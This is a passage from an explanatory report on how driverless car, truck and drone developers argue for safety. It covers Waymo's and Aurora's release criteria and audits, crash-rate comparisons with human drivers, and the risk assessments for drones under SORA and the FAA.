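The twelve results have no common unit. They include a crash rate, a rate of blocked roads, a level of cybersecurity risk and a count of overdue issues. Waymo can convert some of them, for example by estimating how many crashes its stopped cars cause. But to convert the risk of hacking into injuries per million miles, it would need to know how often hackers will take control of a car, and it has no past record to estimate that from.

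The criteria also overlap, which gives reviewers several chances to notice a problem but makes a sum of the results meaningless. A near miss with a cyclist might count towards predicted collision risk, the assessment of vulnerable road users and the high-severity assessment, so adding the three would count one danger three times. The robotaxi company avoided this by dividing injury crashes into groups that don't overlap, but its total of 1.0 still leaves out battery fires, assaults on passengers and many other dangers.

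Some of these risks can't be estimated well, so adding them together would give a total that looked more precise than it was. It would also let a company offset a guess about one risk against a measurement of another. Keeping the results separate makes a bad one harder to hide from the board. But without a rule for combining them, two boards could read the same twelve reports and reach opposite decisions, and nobody could show which was wrong. Suppose a release is predicted to have 10 per cent fewer crashes but to leave twice as many cars stranded near fast roads. After accounting for the crashes that stranded cars cause, the board still has to decide how much delay to other people is acceptable in return for the remaining reduction in crashes. If it wrote down its reasons, a later reviewer could at least check whether it treated similar releases alike.

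### What can an outsider check?

Favarò and colleagues also state that their paper leaves out targets and quantitative benchmarks. Two companies could therefore follow the published process exactly, yet one might require a predicted injury crash rate of half the human rate while the other accepted a rate 5 per cent below it. Both could truthfully publish the same twelve criteria and three levels of approval.

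Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators need to agree on which measurements to use before they can agree on minimum values. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. These are good reasons not to propose a minimum for the whole industry, but they don't explain why Waymo couldn't publish the targets it already uses. Waymo's other papers do explain how it sets some of them, including the human crash rates and the model of an attentive driver.

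Outsiders can check Waymo's list of criteria for kinds of harm it omits, and they can examine the published methods for benchmarks and collision avoidance. Public filings, such as Waymo's January 2026 letter to California's regulators, show which places and vehicles the state has approved. But outsiders can't tell from the two papers what crash rate Waymo predicted for a given release, how many escalated issues were open when the board approved it, what mileage the board allowed, or whether the board followed the committee's advice.

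Favarò and colleagues called the 2023 paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, which introduced that paper, describes a safety case as including "the actual results of validation tests". By that definition, Waymo has published its approach to a safety case but not the case itself.

Crash records after launch fill only part of this gap. Suppose the robotaxi company predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, sets a limit of 1 and then observes 0.9 over many miles. Outsiders have no reason to worry, since the observed rate is less than half the human one. But the company should be alarmed, because its prediction was far too low and the next release will depend on the same simulator. Waymo compares its predictions with results in service, but outsiders can make that comparison only if the company publishes its predictions before launch.

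### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, gives the safety case a more direct part in the decision and will not start driverless operation on a route until the case is complete. Its public Aurora framework begins with the claim that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and divides it into five branches:

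- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every potential safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in case of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

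The first two branches resemble the robotaxi company's claims about ordinary driving and failed parts. The third and fifth concern the organisation, which the small robotaxi argument did not cover.

Aurora selects the claims it needs for each type of operation. According to Aurora (2022), testing with a driver behind the wheel needed about 200 claims, while driverless operation needed almost 500. Driverless operation doesn't need claims about hiring and training test drivers, but the company has to replace everything those drivers did to keep the truck safe. Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which collects evidence. The company then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders can approve the planned operation, restrict it or postpone it.

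According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), when a requirement passes its tests, the team adds the result to the evidence and closes the claim. If it fails, the company resolves the risk, reduces it, or has a board of company leaders accept it. A closed safety case can therefore include known risks the board accepted. The report doesn't give their number or severity, or the performance level that Aurora required for launch. It says the release process also considers business and legal risks. Aurora's outside advisers, including a former head of the American road safety regulator, give their views on safety, but the board makes the launch decision.

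The report also describes simulations of fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on Aurora's Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle the system could have been driving. Even if the simulations are accurate, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent in such crashes. As in Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler, these crashes are also easier to avoid than those started by another road user.

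In March 2025, Aurora committed to closing its safety case for the Dallas–Houston route before launch. It began regular driverless deliveries there at the start of May, "following the closure of its safety case", according to its announcement. By then, its trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver. That distance provided almost no evidence about crash rates, so the decision to launch depended on simulation, supervised driving and engineering analysis.

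Like Waymo, Aurora started with a narrow service. According to its safety report, the trucks would at first drive without a human only in sustained winds of up to 25 mph, and would drive without one in bad weather later. Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025) reported that driverless night runs began on the route in July 2025, when Aurora had three trucks and more than 20,000 driverless miles.

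*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's total had grown to 440,000 miles by June 2026. If none of those miles had included an injury crash, they would support a claim that the rate is at most about 7 injury crashes per million miles. Aurora launched its second generation of trucks in July, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported plans to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August. These permits do not yet allow the companies to run a commercial service.

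The new trucks can also run with nobody aboard. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported that the first generation had carried a safety observer, and that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had yet to approve operation without one. The closed safety case therefore did not settle the question of running without an observer for every company involved. If the observers could step in, Aurora has to allow for their interventions, as it would for a test driver's, before counting those miles as evidence about trucks with nobody aboard.

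Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case, and Favarò and colleagues cite it as an example of a company committing to validate its own determination of safety. Outside assessors can provide a judgement from someone who has seen the evidence, which neither Waymo's papers nor Aurora's framework offers. How much this adds depends on whether the assessors examine the results or only the procedure.

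### What the auditors examined

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited both Waymo and Aurora. Its first audit of Waymo, announced in December 2024, covered only the company's programme for working with police, firefighters and other emergency services (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2025) then reported two more audits, one of its safety case programme and one of its remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation.

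In the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed the company's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check whether they followed those policies. It found that the programme followed a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. To audit remote assistance, TÜV SÜD spent several days on site and compared training and practice with another AVSC guide.

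Aurora commissioned its audit in June 2024. Over two months, TÜV SÜD examined the company's safety management system, which is its standing set of processes for finding and controlling risk. The auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. They judged the system effective and found it exceeded the industry guidance. That guidance also came from the AVSC, and Aurora has been active in the consortium's standards work. The auditors therefore measured the company partly against guidance written by its own industry.

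These audits are useful evidence about a company's process, because interviews with staff make it harder to hide that a published procedure is being ignored. But in the scope that Waymo describes, TÜV SÜD did not decide whether the targets were strict enough or whether a particular release had met them. Waymo concluded that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", which is much more than a review of two programmes can establish. If the robotaxi company passed the same audit, a regulator could trust that it had a sound procedure for checking its claim of at most 1 injury crash per million miles, but would still need to see the result of that check.

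## What does the crash record of driverless fleets show?

Once a fleet carries passengers without drivers, its crash record partly tests what the developer claimed before launch. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* that a lower crash rate does not by itself show an absence of unreasonable risk.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. It does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of what outsiders know about driverless crash rates concerns Waymo.

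### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's September 2026 release covers 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. Its rate is 82 per cent lower, equivalent to 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. The table shows the crash counts implied by the published rates and percentages, with 95 per cent Poisson intervals.

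| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% lower | 77% to 85% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |

To pass the robotaxi company's test, Waymo would have to show that its true rate is at most 1 injury crash per million miles. With 183 crashes, the upper bound on that rate is 0.76 at 95 per cent confidence, so Waymo would pass.

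The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against a benchmark of 93, so for pedestrians as a group, the good average does not hide the extra harm that Koopman worried about. The release does not report children or wheelchair users separately.

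*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Where the Waymo car may have contributed, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. The review relies on Waymo's own crash reports, and a driver who ran into one of its cars might describe the braking differently.

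### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from state records for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven little. It then weights each part of a county by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 1 elsewhere, and do 20 per cent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 1.6, but if the robotaxis do 60 per cent of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 2.8.

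The benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company divides its crashes by only its own miles, so it has to compare the result with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes would make its cars look almost twice as bad.

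Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82, or about 510 fewer crashes instead of 841. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report minor injuries that a human driver might not. But the 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ between cities and that its margin of error is hard to calculate. The intervals in the table do not include this uncertainty. Waymo's count of 183 crashes is large enough that errors in the benchmark probably matter more than chance variation in the count.

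Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments and serious injuries. It counts a crash as serious only if police classified it that way in their report. If Waymo cannot get the report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count of 3 could rise.

The standard benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, used traffic data to match human drivers to Waymo's cars by hour as well as place. Over 127 million miles to September 2025, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the matched drivers (interval 77 to 88) and 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100). Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 53 per cent of the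 injury crashes avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when human drivers are more often drunk or tired.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's total, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. For its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They kept the doubtful cases and excluded 78 per cent of the crashes.

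Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes counted in this comparison over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate is 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The human average includes a lot of driving in Los Angeles, where Waymo drove little at the time, but weighting each city by Waymo's miles only changes the reduction to 67 per cent.

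The judgement about police reports matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of these crashes, and about 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to reach the human one. Across all companies, 16 per cent of the crashes they had judged too minor had some police involvement on record. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44 per cent below the human one.

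In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's figure is based on 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 13. In Waymo's September release, which covers 21 million miles in Austin, the injury crash rate is 84 per cent below the benchmark, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35 per cent below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers all crashes and the second only those with injuries, but the human benchmarks also differ greatly. Teoh and colleagues use a human injury-crash rate of 1.3 per million miles, based on police reports across an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo uses 6.7, which is adjusted for unreported crashes and weighted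 towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is lower than either benchmark, and about half the smaller one, but the 90 per cent reduction depends heavily on the adjustments.

The institute's study answers much of the objection that Waymo evaluates its own safety. Still, Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, because no other source exists. Two of them also helped Waymo researchers write the checklist of good practice for such comparisons.

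### What can anyone claim about deaths?

RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but by June 2026 its driverless cars had been involved in two publicly known fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first, in January 2025, when an SUV in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo car. In the second, in September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck the rider and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025).

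With two fatal crashes, the Poisson upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 6.3 divided by the distance driven, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles because it counts every vehicle involved and leaves out motorways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile.

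At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars were in 2, which is two-thirds fewer, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have 2 or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Another 14 million miles without a fatal crash would have brought that chance below 5 per cent, but extending a test until it passes makes it more likely that a fleet no safer than human drivers will pass.

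The answer also depends on the benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues found that drivers in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo had at least 1.4 times the average rate of the crash outcomes studied. If that held for fatal crashes, the expected number would be about 8 instead of 6, and the chance of seeing 2 or fewer would fall to 1 per cent. In Waymo's published fatal crash benchmarks for 50 urban areas, the rate on surface streets in Memphis is 8.4 times the rate in Boston. Waymo does not yet claim a reduction in deaths, because it has driven too little to show one.

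The 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injury or death should not be used as an estimate of the reduction in deaths alone. Both fatal driverless crashes appear to be among the three in that category, whereas only about one in ten of the human crashes in it would be fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to assume that deaths have fallen as far as serious injuries.

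Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars in both cases, but that does not settle the matter either. A count limited to fatal crashes that Waymo's cars started would be zero, with an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the human benchmark would need the same restriction. In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper published an article titled *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He is still right about deaths, but the evidence on injuries in Waymo's cities is now strong enough to reject his position there.

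### Operators that publish less

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. It redacts the narratives in its reports, and its driverless mileage is not publicly available, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The table shows what two injury crashes would mean at three hypothetical distances.

| Miles driven | Observed rate per million | 95% interval |
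|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 4.0 | 0.5 to 14.4 |
| 2 million | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.7 |

Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, where Tesla runs its service, is 3.25. The fleet could be better or worse than human drivers in the first two rows, and would be clearly better in the third. Nobody can tell which row applies without the mileage.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, some with a test driver aboard. With that many crashes, it would need about 2.8 million miles to show a rate below Waymo's overall benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues also lacked mileage for Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in 2023. They found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that someone would probably or possibly have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a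 rate. They want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driving with and without a human supervisor.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so covers every company that files reports. The mix can show how a fleet's crashes differ from those of human drivers, but not whether the fleet crashes less often. In Waymo's September figures, for example, rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, but Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do.

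### Empty cars, careful drivers and new software

Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody aboard to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and that 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was in the car. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, the 64 crashes would have included about 29 with actual or possible injuries instead of 21. Waymo's rate of such crashes would still be about 60 per cent below the human rate. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference in injury crashes per mile. But Waymo does not publish separate mileage figures for cars with and without passengers, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate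 per mile with a passenger aboard.

Critics also object that the average driver is too low a bar. The transport news site Streetsblog USA (2026) did so in its report on the institute's study. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. In the earlier invented example, leaving out drunk and distracted drivers cut the human rate by a third. The same cut would lower Waymo's benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.5, and Waymo's rate would still be 73 per cent below it. This is only an illustration, but reversing the result would take a far larger correction.

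Waymo's lower injury rate does not seem to come with a shift towards more severe crashes. Three of its 183 injury crashes (about 2 per cent) were serious or fatal, compared with about 6 per cent of injury crashes in the human benchmark. Very minor contacts are a problem mainly for counts of all reported crashes. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

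Waymo's comparison with human drivers omits some harm. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, because police data treat human drivers the same way. This leaves out a crash between two other vehicles passing a robotaxi stopped on a motorway. Understanding AI found two crashes without contact among its 78, so including them would change the rate by only a few per cent. Crash data are much weaker evidence about blocked junctions and delayed ambulances, which safety advocates raised with Hawkins (2026) of The Verge, because a patient who dies after an ambulance arrives late does not appear in any crash report. Waymo sets targets for such disruption when it approves a release, but has not published its results against them.

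The record also mixes many software versions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo installed a new version on all its driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June 2026. At the fleet's recent pace, that version can account for at most about 8 million of the 271 million miles. Waymo responds that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that most of the miles are recent.

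Comparing successive releases gives a rough check. Waymo's previous release, which covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, gave 0.71 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.91. If Waymo used the same method both times, its cars had 26 or 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June, or about 0.5 per million. The benchmark for those miles also fell, to about 3.2. Waymo's rate was therefore about 83 per cent below the benchmark, almost the same as before, so its crash rate may have fallen because the cars drove more on easier streets.

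Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected instead that injuries across San Francisco have not fallen, with 2,896 in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 75 or more between two such years. Streetsblog also noted that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove 6.5 million miles there in 2023, while human drivers drove 24 billion on the same kinds of road, and a fleet with less than 0.03 per cent of the traffic cannot visibly change a city's total. These figures are evidence against any suggestion that Waymo's cars have already made a whole city safer, but not against the cars themselves.

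### Has anyone checked a prediction?

No developer appears to have published its pre-launch prediction of a release's crash rate and compared it with the actual rate. Waymo describes its public crash data as validation of its safety framework after deployment. The data show that the cars did better than human drivers, but they don't show that the framework predicted how much better.

The closest thing to a published prediction is Waymo's 2021 simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo had driven less than half a million driverless miles by the end of that year, so nearly all of its record came later. In the simulation, the software made no difference in only three crashes, all of which involved another vehicle hitting Waymo's car from behind. Both real fatal crashes also began with a vehicle running into others from behind, and crashes of that type have fallen least in Waymo's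 injury data. The simulation therefore identified a real limit of the technology, though it did not predict a crash rate.

A prediction can be simple and still be checkable. If the robotaxi company published its forecast of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles before launch, anyone could calculate that it should have between 16 and 35 injury crashes in its first 50 million miles. A count outside that range would be a sign that the forecast was wrong.

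## How is the case made for drones?

A small delivery drone carries nobody, so its safety case is mainly about the people underneath it and the people in other aircraft. For people on the ground, the risk is a short multiplication:

deaths per flight hour = λ × A × D × h

where λ is how often the drone goes out of control per flight hour, A is the area in which a falling drone would hit someone, D is the number of people per unit of area, and h is the chance that a person in that area is unprotected and dies.

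Suppose a parcel company's drone is 1 metre across and loses control once in 1,000 flight hours. For a drone of this size, European regulators take A to be 6.5 m². Over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.013 people on average. If they were all outdoors and the impact always killed, the drone would cause 13 deaths per million flight hours. If roofs protected nine people in ten, it would cause 1.3. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, it would cause about 0.3 even with everyone outdoors. Moving the route from the suburb to the farmland would therefore cut expected deaths by a factor of 40. A robotaxi company has much less freedom to choose less populated routes, because its passengers want to go where other people are.

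EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the formula behind A. For a drone up to 1 metre across it is

A = 2r × 1.8 / tan 35° + ½πr²

where r is half the drone's width plus 0.3 metres for the person's body, 1.8 metres is the person's height, and 35° is the angle at which the drone comes down. This gives 5.1 m² for the parcel drone, a little below the standard 6.5. The standard figure for a 3-metre drone is 65 m². A developer can calculate its own area if the standard one seems too cautious. In EASA's example, a 3.4-metre drone with a calculated area of 62 m² moves down into the 3-metre class.

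The multiplication assumes that the drone is no more likely to fall where people are than anywhere else along its route. That is doubtful for deliveries, because the drone descends at the delivery point, where somebody may be waiting.

### From a flight plan to an assurance level

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by a group of national aviation authorities called JARUS, turns this arithmetic into a procedure. It covers flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need full aircraft certification. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

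The table follows the parcel company through the ten steps.

| Step | The parcel company's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the operation | Flights at 100 metres over a suburb, beyond the pilot's sight |
| 2. Find the ground risk class | 1-metre drone, fewer than 5,000 people per km²: class 5 |
| 3. Take credit for ground mitigations | Roofs shelter most people: class 4 |
| 4. Find the air risk class, from a to d | Low flight over a built-up area: class c |
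| 5. Take credit for avoiding busy airspace | Routes and hours with few helicopters: class b |
| 6. Find the requirement for avoiding aircraft | Low |
| 7. Read off the assurance level, from I to VI | Level III |
| 8. Find the requirement for staying inside the permitted area | Low |
| 9. List the safety objectives | 17 objectives, with the strength of evidence set by level III |
| 10. Assemble the documents | A portfolio of claims, arguments and evidence |

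The assurance level in step 7, which SORA calls the SAIL, sets how often the drone may go out of control. Each point of ground risk represents roughly a tenfold change in the risk to people on the ground. A parachute that cuts this risk by 90 per cent therefore lowers the ground risk class by one point, and one that cuts it by 99 per cent lowers it by two. With a 90 per cent parachute, the parcel company would move from ground risk class 4 to class 3 and from assurance level III to level II. But if it failed to justify air risk class b in step 5, it would need level IV with or without the parachute, because a parachute does not protect a helicopter pilot from a collision with the drone.

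These tenfold steps are coarse. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, with nine in ten protected by roofs, a drone that just met level III would cause about 3 deaths per million hours, three times the target. Other assumptions are cautious. For example, the company must use the highest population density anywhere under the route and its safety buffer, even if the drone crosses that spot in seconds.

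In Step 9, JARUS also rates each safety measure by how much it reduces risk and by how well the company has shown this. The lower of the two ratings counts. At the low grade of evidence, the company only declares that it meets the objective, so even an excellent parachute would be rated low. At the medium grade, the company supplies evidence, usually tests or operating data. At the high grade, a competent third party checks the claim.

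Step 8 concerns flyaways, in which a drone leaves its permitted area out of control and comes down somewhere else. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), from a Dutch operators' association, argues that SORA's assumptions about them have no basis in real data. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the association's members and four large foreign operators reported one flyaway in 1,411,183 flight hours, while SORA assumes about one in 10,000. SORA's figure would predict about 141. (DroneXL converts the count to one in 714,000 hours, but it is one in 1.4 million.)

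The operators reported their own flyaways to a group that wants lighter rules, but underreporting alone would explain a gap this large only if they had left out nearly all of them. Part of the gap may exist because the two figures describe different drones. European guidance allows one flyaway in 10,000 hours for a drone that only just meets level III, and most drones in the survey were probably better than that.

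### How many flight hours count as proof?

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the highest tolerable rate of loss of control at 10^(−SAIL) per flight hour. By the Poisson bound given earlier, the required test length in flight hours is three divided by that rate, with no loss of control. The UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts these hours for SAILs I to IV in its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*. The last two rows of the table extend the same rule.

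| SAIL | Tolerable losses of control | Hours without a failure | Time for 20 drones flying 4 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | Less than a day |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 4 days |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1 year |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| VI | 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 103 years |

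A start-up can do the whole test in a season at level III, but nobody can at level VI. The UK CAA considers the method infeasible above level V, and EASA, in its 2022 document, accepts it only up to level III. Beyond that, developers need the methods of conventional aviation, such as failure analysis and strict control of how engineers write software. In replies to comments on its rules, EASA acknowledged that applicants found the jump from level IV to level V steep, but kept it because the risks are higher.

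Testing is practical at the lower levels because it measures losses of control instead of deaths. In the suburb, where most people are under roofs, only about one loss of control in 770 would kill someone. Showing directly that the drone causes less than one death per million hours would take 3 million flight hours. The company flies 3,000 hours and bases the rest of its claim on population maps and the size of the drone.

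As with the robotaxi fleet, a drone twice as good as required would usually fail even a 3,000-hour test. It would need to be ten times better than the limit to have a 74 per cent chance of passing.

The flight hours also count only for the design that was tested. EASA requires developers to freeze the design before the test starts and to analyse the root cause of any failure that breaches the pass criteria. If the design changes, the developer may have to run extra tests before the earlier hours count again, or in extreme cases restart the testing. The flights have to cover the conditions of the intended service, and the developer should assume that customers will employ pilots with limited experience.

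The UK CAA warns that flight hours don't allow an accurate analysis of some software and electronics. It asks for other evidence, such as model checking, in which a program searches the software's possible states for dangerous ones. For example, in December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. American investigators' records attributed the crashes to false readings from the lidar, which had become more sensitive to rain after a software update. The drones cut their motors in the air as if they had landed. Hours flown in dry weather, or on the earlier software, would have provided little evidence of this fault. Crashes so close together also contradict the assumption that failures are independent.

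UK CAA also lets operators use flight experience to qualify for a higher approval level. In its example, a company with level II approval flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may receive level III approval and fly over areas with up to 5,000, if nothing else about the operation changes. Koopman objects to this kind of bootstrapping for cars because it exposes the public to risk while the evidence accumulates. A 1-metre drone that only just met level II would lose control about 30 times in 3,000 hours, but even if the company kept flying after every failure, the drone would hit only about 0.1 people on average. Koopman's objection is therefore much weaker for a light drone over a thinly populated area than for a two-tonne car in a city.

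### Matternet's M2 and the American test

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, also relies on test flights, but uses them to approve an aircraft's design. This approval is called a type certificate. Airliner makers earn one by showing that each system meets detailed requirements. For some drones, the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* instead describes a "durability and reliability" process, in which the applicant demonstrates that the complete drone is reliable and controllable.

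The M2, a four-rotor drone made by the American company Matternet, was the first non-military drone to receive a US type certificate. The FAA gives its maximum weight as 29 pounds, including 4 pounds of cargo, and its proposed operating height as up to 400 feet. Matternet applied in May 2018 and received the certificate in September 2022. In the meantime, it delivered medical supplies with UPS under an exemption, according to Aerospace America.

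FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) lists functions that Matternet had to demonstrate by test. The pilot must be able to end a flight safely and to regain command after the radio link drops, and the electrical system must be able to power everything on board. The durability flights must produce no failure that leads to loss of flight, loss of control, escape from the permitted area, or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery zone.

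The criteria permit no serious failures, but they don't fix the number of test hours, and zero failures means little without that number. Matternet said that completing the "four-year rigorous evaluation" proves the M2's safety and reliability, but four years is how long the process lasted, and an outsider can't tell from that how many hours the drone was tested.

The American and European tests also count failures differently. An emergency landing inside the recovery zone doesn't fail the American test, but SORA counts any unplanned termination of a flight as a loss of control, even inside the permitted area. A developer that wants to use flight hours from the American test in Europe would have to reclassify its emergency landings.

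A certificate is also tied to operating limits. In its final criteria for Amazon's earlier MK27, the FAA changed the basis of the durability tests from population density to the limits prescribed for the drone's operating environment (FAA, 2022). Amazon had not asked for approval to fly in known icing, so its tests didn't need to cover it.

### When the parachute line broke

The M2 had already been in two accidents in Zurich, where it carried laboratory samples for Swiss Post. In January 2019 one came down in the lake under its parachute. In May another had trouble in flight and released its parachute, but the line tore, and the drone fell into woodland near a group of young children. Nobody was hurt. Swiss Post suspended its flights, and the revised design had two reinforced parachute lines instead of one.

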